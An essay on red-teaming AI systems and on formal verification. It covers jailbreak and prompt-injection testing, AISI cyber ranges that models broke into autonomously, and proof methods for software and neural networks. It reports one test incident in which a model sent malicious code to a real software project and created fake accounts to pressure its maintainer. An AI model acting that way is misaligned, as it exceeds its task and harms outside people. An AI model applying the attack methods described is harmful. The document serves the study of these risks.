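The developer can then stop the attack by blocking any one step in the chain. Fixing a conventional flaw is usually the most reliable option, since nobody has a dependable fix for prompt injection. OpenAI credits quick exchanges with the government testers for resolving the vulnerabilities.

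Finally, the team repeats the attack to test the fix. One failure means little if the attack used to work half the time. Even if the fix did nothing, the attack would fail three times in a row one time in eight, and twenty times in a row about one time in a million. These repeats test only the old attack, so the testers should also look for a way around the fix.

### The practice in the late 2010s

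By 2020 a growing number of AI companies had red teams, but Brundage and colleagues found that good practice was mostly at an early stage. Few developers knew much about threat modelling or attacks on machine learning. The 2018 report had singled out attacks on models and AI-assisted hacking as ready for red teaming. CleverHans and the NIPS contest had made a start on attacks on models, while many of the worries about AI-assisted hacking were still hypothetical.

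For hacking, the example to follow was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US military's research agency DARPA launched in 2014. Teams built programs that had to work without human help to find flaws in software, prove that the flaws were real and repair them without slowing the software down. In the 2015 qualifying round, 28 teams had 24 hours to examine 131 programs, and together they found flaws in 99. The best seven teams' machines competed for eleven hours in Las Vegas in August 2016. The Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure won $2 million with its machine, Mayhem.

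The highest attack score came from combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and detects crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and solves for a value that sends the program down a particular path. If a program reaches a flaw only when its input equals 7,391,206, a fuzzer guessing 32-bit numbers at random has about one chance in four billion per try, while symbolic execution can solve for the number directly.

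The 2018 report proposed similar exercises with more kinds of attack, including tricking people, to find out how much skill the attacks take and how well they work. It also raised open questions about who should run the exercises, what would make them do so, and how organisations could share lessons without teaching criminals. The most important was whether red teams could find most of the serious faults, or whether the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker can try something, was too broad.

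Two years later, Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers run red team exercises and share their practices and tools. They suggested a community of specialists from different organisations, which could spot attacks that work across the industry and give small companies access to a good team. Trade secrets were one obstacle. They also warned in a footnote that collaboration might make everyone's methods too similar and create a false sense of security.

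A technique that biologists use to count fish can also estimate how many flaws red teams have missed. Two teams examine the same system separately. Team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B caught half of A's flaws, so it probably caught about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. If the teams had learned the same methods, however, all 15 of B's flaws might also be on A's list, and the same calculation would give a total of 20, with none left to find. The estimate is reliable only if the teams' findings are independent. Shared methods increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the system look safer than it is.

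### "Skilled attackers found nothing, so it is secure"

A company that has paid for a red team exercise will want to draw this conclusion. The argument needs several premises:

1. The team would have found a serious fault if there was one.
2. The team would have reported it, and the people relying on the result would have heard.
3. The system now in use is the one that the team attacked.
4. Real attackers will not have more skill, time or access than the team.

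When a red team finds no fault, it is hard to know whether it missed one, especially in a language model, because testers learn what a model can do mostly by trying things. Goldstein and Sastry mention a finding that putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance, which few testers would have guessed. If a model fails at a harmful task, a better prompt or an extra tool might have made it succeed. Testers can reduce this doubt by training a copy of the model to do the task. If the copy still can't do it, the original probably can't either. CAISI's testers came close to missing a fault for a different reason, since they could have stopped when they thought the two flaws were useless.

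Reporting can fail as well. Staff who believe their company wants to ship a product may play down what they find or not test for new risks. Outside testers often sign agreements that limit what they may say in public. Goldstein and Sastry also worry that a company might design an exercise mainly to reassure regulators.

Systems change after a red-team test. If a bank's engineers let its chatbot open accounts in June, a clean report from March does not cover that ability.

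The AI models available to attackers are also improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated how long a hacking task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that newer models then beat the trend. At that pace the length grows about sixfold in a year, so a red-team report from last year describes a much weaker attacker.

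Even a large test in which every attack fails only puts an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a company makes 300 independent attempts to break its chatbot's rules, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 1 per cent. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate 95 per cent limit.

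An attacker may try more than once, and with p at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The true chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, may be far lower than 1 per cent, but the test can't show that. For an attacker with 100 tries to have less than a 1 per cent chance of success, p has to be about one in 10,000, and it takes roughly 30,000 trials without a successful attack to support that figure.

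Attackers don't pick their attempts at random either. The chatbot might refuse every fraudulent request in plain English but obey requests written in a particular cipher. A sample of 300 ordinary requests would almost certainly miss this, while someone who knows about the cipher would succeed every time and could post it online for others to use. The calculation above gives a limit only for the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

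### Company and government red teams now

Skilled attackers usually find some weakness in a chatbot. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarised two years of work by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This is useful evidence of how much effort an attack takes, though several hours is not much for a criminal group, and only one person has to find the jailbreak.

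Companies can use their own staff or outside contractors for red teaming. Staff know the systems best but may share the same blind spots or know little about fields such as biological weapons. Contractors bring wider expertise. Goldstein and Sastry also describe a third party, such as a government institute, that would oversee the testing, set rules on what testers may publish, and vet each tester once instead of once per company. They compare this body to the American insurers' institute that crash-tests cars.

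Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. OpenAI's arrangements with CAISI and AISI, by contrast, began as voluntary agreements. Goldstein and Sastry suggested that governments could carry out a few mandatory tests and leave a larger number of lower-risk tests to the companies.

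Much of the work is now automated, with programs that write and score attacks in a similar way to those of Nasr and colleagues. It helps that judging whether an attack worked is often easier than thinking of one. Programs can also try many tedious variations, and their number isn't limited by hiring. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improve its safeguards. Its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement covers only the attacks in that set, and an attacker needs only one request from the 8.5 per cent that the model did not refuse.

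Automated attackers also help defenders. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of their research platform for set-up mistakes, and AISI reported that they found and fixed several real problems. DARPA revived the idea of its Cyber Grand Challenge with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 70 flaws in software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 (77 per cent) and repaired 43. Teams in the previous year's semifinal had found 37 per cent.

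Because the organisers know how many flaws they planted, they can directly answer the 2018 question about finding most of the serious faults. Seven teams' systems together found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and missed 16. Those 16 are enough for an attacker, and natural flaws may be harder to find.

Outside testers also publish results with enough detail for readers to criticise the test design. Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the "easy" tasks, 30 per cent of the "medium" and 39 per cent of the "hard". GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved an "elite" task. Both did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to difficulty,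 but the improvement between models is clear.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has come closest to measuring how well AI can hack, as the 2018 report asked. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model can attempt a whole break-in. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of the network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately included a route to full control.

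In a harder range called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, they planted no attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design, which AISI developed with the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its office, management and research computers have separate sets of accounts and permissions, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and security software runs on the network's computers.

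Each model started on a computer with network access but no login details. Its goal was to get the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's main administrator. On Windows, someone with the hash can often log in without knowing the password. The models received no help beyond this goal.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

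GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so the rule for clean trials puts its success rate there at 78 per cent or higher, with 95 per cent confidence.

How far the result applies to real companies is less clear. Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack:

- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. AISI describes this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise".
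- The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Real networks also have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as forgotten old machines and employees whom an attacker can trick. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

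AISI ran the models without the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such requests. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. The test answers part of the 2018 question. On a network like this one that nobody is monitoring, an attacker would need a goal, a few hundred dollars and a model that doesn't refuse. The test did not cover tricking people, which the 2018 report wanted to include, or a live defence.

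OpenAI's safety rules rate a model's cyber ability "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. One, which closely matches this test, is that the model can plan and carry out new attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI had already said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that a clean test can mean little, because a company that had tried only that model on this network could have reported that an advanced AI attacker found no way in. The specialists who built the network also misjudged its difficulty. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

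AISI plans to close the gap in the router for the next version. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who start inside, which should show how much of the models' success came from their head start.

### What happens to the findings

Computer security specialists usually report a flaw privately to the product's maker, and commonly give the maker a fixed period to repair it before they publish. In 2018 it was unclear whether this would suit AI. The report raised the possibility that people should simply presume AI systems vulnerable, in which case private warnings would serve little purpose. It also raised the question of what the equivalent of a software patch would be. Engineers can often fix a conventional bug by changing a few lines of code, but if they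 retrain a model to resist one adversarial example, others usually remain. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent included both kinds of problem, and private reporting worked because OpenAI could repair the conventional part.

Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to try paying outsiders to find bias and safety problems, as software companies already did for security bugs. By 2020, these bug bounties had paid out many millions of dollars. They thought a developer might sometimes pay for reports of flaws it couldn't fix, because accurate warnings are useful to customers. They also warned that badly designed bounties could draw talented people into unimportant work, and that the pool of bounty hunters might be too small to provide much assurance.

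The 2018 report also raised the question of whether governments or charities could pay where software makers would not. DARPA did something similar with its contest, planning $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and fix flaws. Some of the finalists' systems are now free for anyone to use. DARPA and a US health research agency added $1.4 million to help the teams put their systems into real use.

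Sharing incidents is harder to encourage, because a company that admits a failure embarrasses itself so that others can learn from it. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral organisation collect confidential reports and remove the names. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, had already started a public database, but its volunteers and contractors were gathering cases that were already public.

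In 2026 AISI reported an incident in its own testing. Its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and had left internet access on so that the models could work as a human attacker would. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI explained how its own set-up had contributed. A government tester can be this open more easily than a company with competitors. The case also shows that it is harder for a red team to avoid lasting damage, as the 2018 definition requires, when the attacker is a model working alone. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

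## Formal verification and what a proof covers

A red team can report only on the attacks it tried. Formal verification is an attempt to cover every case at once. Engineers write down exactly what a system must do, then prove mathematically that it does so under stated assumptions. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task as:

E, M ⊨ P

M is the system, E is the environment it works in, and P is the specification, the property it should have. The symbol ⊨ stands for "satisfies", so the line means that M has property P when it works in E.

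### A proof about a small program

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a search program. The program receives a list of whole numbers in ascending order and must find the first position of a number k, counting from 0. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the right answer for 20 is position 1.

Here M is the program's code. E contains the code's assumptions, which are that the list is sorted and has at most 200,000 entries. P requires the answer to be the smallest position that holds k, or −1 if k isn't in the list.

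The code narrows its search with two markers, lo and hi, which start at 0 and 5, the length of the list. In each round, the program looks at the entry halfway between them. If that entry is smaller than k, lo moves to the position just after it. Otherwise, hi moves to that entry's position. In the search for 20, hi moves to 2 and then to 1, and then lo moves to 1. The markers have met, so the program checks that position 1 holds 20.

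The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true in every round. Here the invariant is that every entry before lo is smaller than k and every entry from hi onwards is at least k. It is true at the start, when there are no such entries. Each round keeps it true because the list is in order, so if the middle entry is smaller than k, everything before it is too. The gap between lo and hi shrinks every round, so they must meet, and if k is in the list, they meet at its first occurrence. This argument covers every permitted list, which testing could not do.

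The argument fails without E. If the list is not sorted, as in 3, 2, 3, the same code finds the 3 at position 2 and misses the one at position 0.

Assumptions can also go unnoticed. Many older versions of this program found the middle by adding lo and hi and halving the sum. The programming author Jon Bentley gave a proof of that method that is correct for whole numbers of any size. But a computer's integers have a maximum, and the sum could exceed it when the list had over a billion entries. In 2006 Joshua Bloch of Google reported that Java's standard library had contained this error for about nine years.

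For larger systems, engineers use software called a verifier. The engineer supplies models of the system and its environment along with the property to be proved, and the verifier answers yes or no (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a case in which the system violates the property. A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it can settle every case, given enough time. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to prove a true property.

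### seL4 and CompCert

The 2018 report on malicious use cited two programs as evidence that proofs are possible for complex software. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein's team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code match an abstract description of what the kernel should do. The proof implies that the code has no buffer overflows, the flaws that let an intruder write past the end of a block of memory. Testing had found 16 errors in the code, and the proof work exposed another 144. The proof took around 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools for it.

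The team assumed the correctness of the compiler (which translates C into the processor's instructions), the processor, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of hand-written machine-level code. Later proofs checked the translated instructions for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They also showed that the kernel enforces its rules about who may read or change what. The original proofs did not cover timing side channels.

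CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria built together with a proof that the translated program behaves only in ways the C original allows. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers on random programs and found more than 325 bugs in total. CompCert's bugs were outside the proof. Some were in the unproved part that reads the C code, and another came from a description of the processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. After Leroy's team fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong translations.

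The Utah results are good evidence that proofs remove errors, and they also show where to look for the remaining ones. An attacker can cause errors in a verified system by making one of the proof's assumptions false. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In the best-known technique, Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits in the next row flip. The theorem about the software is still true, but it assumes that memory keeps what a program stores there.

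### Three properties to prove about an AI system

The 2018 report also discusses whether AI systems could be formally verified. It records "substantial skepticism" at its workshop, because modern AI systems are so complex. Each added part multiplies the number of states a verifier must consider. A program with 300 on-off switches has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The report still names three properties that would be worth proving.

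One property to be proved was that a system's internal processes attain the goals specified for it. Whether anyone can specify a goal formally depends on the goal. For a delivery robot, "stay inside this building" can be written as a set of coordinates, but "be useful to the staff" cannot. The contributors acknowledged this difficulty.

Another property was that a system's goals stay the same when an adversary tries to change them. If the goals are stored in a file, this is an ordinary security property, much like the access rules that seL4 enforces, because it only requires that nobody alter the file without permission. A chatbot has no such file, and a prompt injection can make it follow an outsider's instructions without changing its weights. To specify resistance to prompt injection, someone would have to define whose instructions count in every text the chatbot might read.

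A bound on how far inputs can deceive the system is relatively easy to write down. For a given photograph x, every altered copy within distance r must get the same label as x. Researchers call this pointwise robustness because it concerns one input at a time. Proving it for some photographs gives no guarantee for others that nobody has checked. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues reported that neither this kind of specification nor the methods for proving it were mature enough to support claims about a system's security. The proof methods have improved since, but the limits of the specification remain.

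### What a pedestrian looks like

Pointwise robustness also depends on a person having labeled each photograph correctly. A specification of the classifier would have to define the right label for any photograph. Seshia and colleagues give the example of the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects. A pedestrian may be in a wheelchair, behind an umbrella or half hidden by a van, and a poster on a bus may show a person who isn't there. Nobody can write rules about pixel values that sort all these cases correctly, so engineers train a network on examples instead. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) call writing a specification for such a component "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

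Seshia and colleagues suggest writing a specification for the whole car instead of its recognition system. For example, the specification could require the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving.

Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car against a rule of this kind. The car had to steer round a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones, with a neural network estimating the distance to the cones. Their software varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time, using the results of earlier runs to search for worse ones. It found that when the vehicle behind the cones was orange, the network missed the cones, and the car changed lanes too late and crashed. If the search had found no failures, that would have been the same kind of evidence as a red-team report with no findings, not a proof.

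The problem would return in a proof for a real car. The simulator has an exact record of where everything is, but a real car has to rely on its sensors, so a proof that it keeps its distance must assume that the sensors and the network detect the objects around it. The problem of recognising a pedestrian has moved from P to E. This can still be progress, because radar can measure the distance to something without recognising it, and an assumption about radar is easier to test than one about every possible photograph.

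E, the environment, is also hard to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. Verifiers commonly deal with an uncertain environment by letting it do anything within set limits, but if those limits allow a pedestrian to appear anywhere at any moment, no moving car can be proved safe. Seshia and colleagues also note that some systems go on learning after the proof, that existing tools mostly gave yes-or-no answers when engineers needed probabilities, and that there was no theory for combining learned parts with ordinary ones. They recommend that the car check its assumptions while driving, so that it can react when the proof no longer applies.

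For a machine-learning model, Wing replaces E with D, a description of the data the model will meet:

D, M ⊨ P

A proof needs to cover only the kind of data a model is meant to handle, not all possible data. A recruitment model, for example, should be fair to future applicants who resemble the ones it was trained on, and somebody has to define "resemble". Wing acknowledges that this can be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. She suggests checking D separately with statistical methods, or starting from a description simple enough for a person to inspect. She also accepts that verification is limited to what people can formalise. Some privacy properties have exact definitions, but "ethical" may never have one.

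### The code and chips around a model

Much of an AI system is ordinary software and hardware, whose specifications are easier to write. Brundage and colleagues describe what a static analysis tool, which looks for errors in code without running it, found in YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images. The tool found memory leaks, where the program failed to close files or release memory it had finished with, and possible divisions by zero in the training code. Many calls also did not check the validity of the data they returned, so the program could load wrong but plausible weights. An attacker might use faults like these, which adversarial training would not fix.

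In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill of Stanford built Certigrad, a system for training models, in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. Certigrad estimates gradients by random sampling, and they proved that the estimates are correct on average. A model they trained with it performed about as well as one trained with TensorFlow, Google's standard software. The proof assumes that numbers are exact, although computers round them, and that an outside library does matrix arithmetic correctly. It also does not cover the quality of the training data, so a model could learn from poisoned examples even if Certigrad estimated its gradients correctly.

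GPUVerify, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, checks programs for graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. These programs run as thousands of simultaneous threads. If two threads use the same memory location without coordinating, and at least one of them writes to it, the result can depend on which gets there first. Checking every combination of threads would be impractical, so GPUVerify reasons about two arbitrary threads and assumes the others could do anything to shared memory. Because the two threads are arbitrary, proving that they can't conflict proves it for every pair. The real threads can't do just anything, so this assumption causes some false alarms.

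Chip makers have used formal methods for decades. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, but engineers who split the problem into parts checked a proof for such a circuit in 7.5 hours. Chip makers still rely heavily on random simulation for whole chips. Formal methods also suit the small, critical parts of secure enclaves.

Programs in Python, the main language of machine-learning research, are notoriously hard to verify because they can change the type of a variable as they run, for instance from a number to text. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues called this a large gap that needed immediate attention, since safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars were using the language.

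### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, beyond its code. The 17 researchers behind the proposal include Russell, Tegmark, Seshia and Wing. Their argument has four premises:

1. Testing alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe enough.
2. Engineers can build an adequate world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
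3. People can write a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable.
4. A verifier can prove that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model, or can put a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

In Wing's notation, the world model is E and the safety specification is P.

To support their claim about testing, Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and users got round its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The bridge example is stronger evidence for the value of theory than for the value of proof. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that predictions about bridges and drones are always estimates,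 and that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee of the kind proposed.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed it on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If proofs eliminated the software risk, the chance of failure would fall only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Dickson also accuses the proposal's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that they don't, because a specification can include a permitted probability of harm.

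The world model has drawn the most criticism. One proposed use is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that it can't make certain pathogens. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect simulator would need the starting state of a real body, and mapping about a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

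Steve Omohundro, one of the 17, replied in a discussion of the criticisms that nobody had proposed such a simulation. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to refuse all others. Engineers can specify exactly what it means for a sequence to be on the list. I find no engineering gap in that reply, but no proof would cover the board's biological judgement. Researchers who need a new sequence would also have to wait for approval.

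Nora Ammann, another of the 17, gives a more general reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. If a model only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and the temperature never goes higher, a proof that covers every value up to 50 covers the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people in a similar way, by having the verifier check every behaviour in a broad class instead of predicting one. Critics doubt that such a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to prove anything useful, which is the same problem as with the parked car. One critic asked how anybody would set such limits on human psychology, which the proposal would need if an AI system might manipulate the people it talks to.

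Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If its chance of error is at most q per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and 37 per cent for 10,000. It weakens quickly over long periods, and someone still has to justify the value of q.

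In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues that a world model only shifts the developer's problem to convincing everyone that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and theirs makes them explicit. They would also monitor the assumptions during use and switch to a simpler backup system if an assumption failed, which is an advantage if the monitor detects the failure in time.

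The main difficulty in writing a safety specification is specifying harm. Whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it, and Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that easily measured substitutes for harm tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them. They recommend starting with narrower tasks, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a chip that works only in a certain place. Their critics say it is inconsistent for supporters to use well-understood tasks to show that the approach is feasible, then cite powerful general-purpose AI to show why it matters.

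Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verifiers can't handle the few billion weights of even a small language model, and that treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. Omohundro largely agrees about language models and proposes a gatekeeper. The AI system may compute its answer by any method, but it must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof before the answer takes effect. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. An error in the weights then leaves the user without an answer but does no harm, as long as the specification and world model are right.

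Tegmark describes another way to avoid verifying a network's weights directly in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Automated tools extracted the method a small network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as a Python program. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best.

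One sceptic, who attended the workshop where the group drafted the proposal, dismissed it in 2025 as "vaporware", a product that is advertised but never delivered. A supporter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that the British research agency ARIA and others were funding projects to test it. The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Ammann doesn't claim that the approach solves every AI risk, and Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be used alongside other methods. The gatekeeper is convincing where a short rule separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, as with the DNA list, but nobody in the dispute has offered a specification for open-ended conversation.

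### When AI writes the proofs

Labour was another obstacle. seL4 took 20 person-years, and few organisations could spare that much labour for software they expected to change. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems took over much of this work. In July 2025 Harmonic announced that its AI had written machine-checked proofs for five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In December Chenyuan Yang and colleagues published *VeruSAGE*, a test on 849 proof tasks from eight real software systems written in Rust. The best combination of model and tools completed more than 80 per cent of the tasks.

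A machine-checked proof is unusually safe to accept from an AI, because the checker rejects any invalid step. But the checker can't check whether the specification matches what the user wanted. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well models write specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each model had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per problem to turn a plain English description into a formal specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

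A specification can be too strict or too loose about either the input or the answer. In the search program, requiring each entry to be larger than the one before is too strict, because it rules out the list with three 20s. Accepting any position that holds k is too loose. Suppose an office door uses the program to look up badges, and the first entry for each badge shows its current status. Code that returned a later entry could admit someone whose badge the company had cancelled, and a verifier using this rule would still certify the code as correct.

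To catch these errors, the researchers ran each specification on concrete cases drawn from the contest's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one.

| Model | Specifications that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% |
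| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5% to 25.5% |

Without the cases that a specification ought to reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent, much higher than it did. Loose specifications are more dangerous for security than overly strict ones, which usually cause a visible failure when they reject correct code.

Models often failed to write a correct specification for problems they could solve in code. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification and also attempted the program, it solved 153 correctly in Python. This suggests that writing the specification is now the bottleneck for contest problems, though the study didn't measure how well the same models could prove their programs correct. Some of the failures, especially among the open-weight models, were errors in the Verus language rather than misunderstandings of the problem.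 Newer models will probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

Contest problems are a favourable case because their statements are precise, with exact limits on the input, and each fits in a single file. A company that wants a secure payment system starts with a much vaguer request, and verifying a self-driving car still requires an account of what its sensors will detect. AI-written proofs make it easier to show that M satisfies P, but someone still has to choose P and justify E.

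Having an AI review the specification catches only some mistakes. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. Running a specification on cases that it should reject is more reliable and takes little effort. It can still miss mistakes, so someone who understands what the software is for should read the specification before relying on the proof.

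## Proving properties of a neural network

Pointwise robustness is easy to state, but proving it differs from proving a search program correct. A proof about a search program can follow a few readable steps, but a neural network has thousands or millions of learned numbers, so the proof has to be based on the arithmetic the network does with them.

### Why the proof is hard

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the total z through a simple function. Verification research has mostly dealt with one such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

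ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function leaves a unit's total of 3 unchanged and turns a total of −3 into 0. Researchers call the unit active when the total is positive and inactive when it is negative. Without such a function, a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum, and its largest value over a range of inputs would be easy to find.

For any fixed choice of active units, the network is a weighted sum again. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within limits, can then check the property. But each unit can be on or off, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, as many as the program with 300 switches had states. Many of these cases can't occur for any permitted input, but a verifier has to find out which.

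A fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any permitted input gives a certain kind of output is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for deciding every case would also lead to fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those.

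Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each naming three true-or-false statements, of which at least one must be true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can then check a condition on q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for each condition is 1 if any of its three statements is true and 0 if none is. Where a condition includes the opposite of a statement x, the network uses 1 − x. A final unit adds up the results, and with n conditions the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

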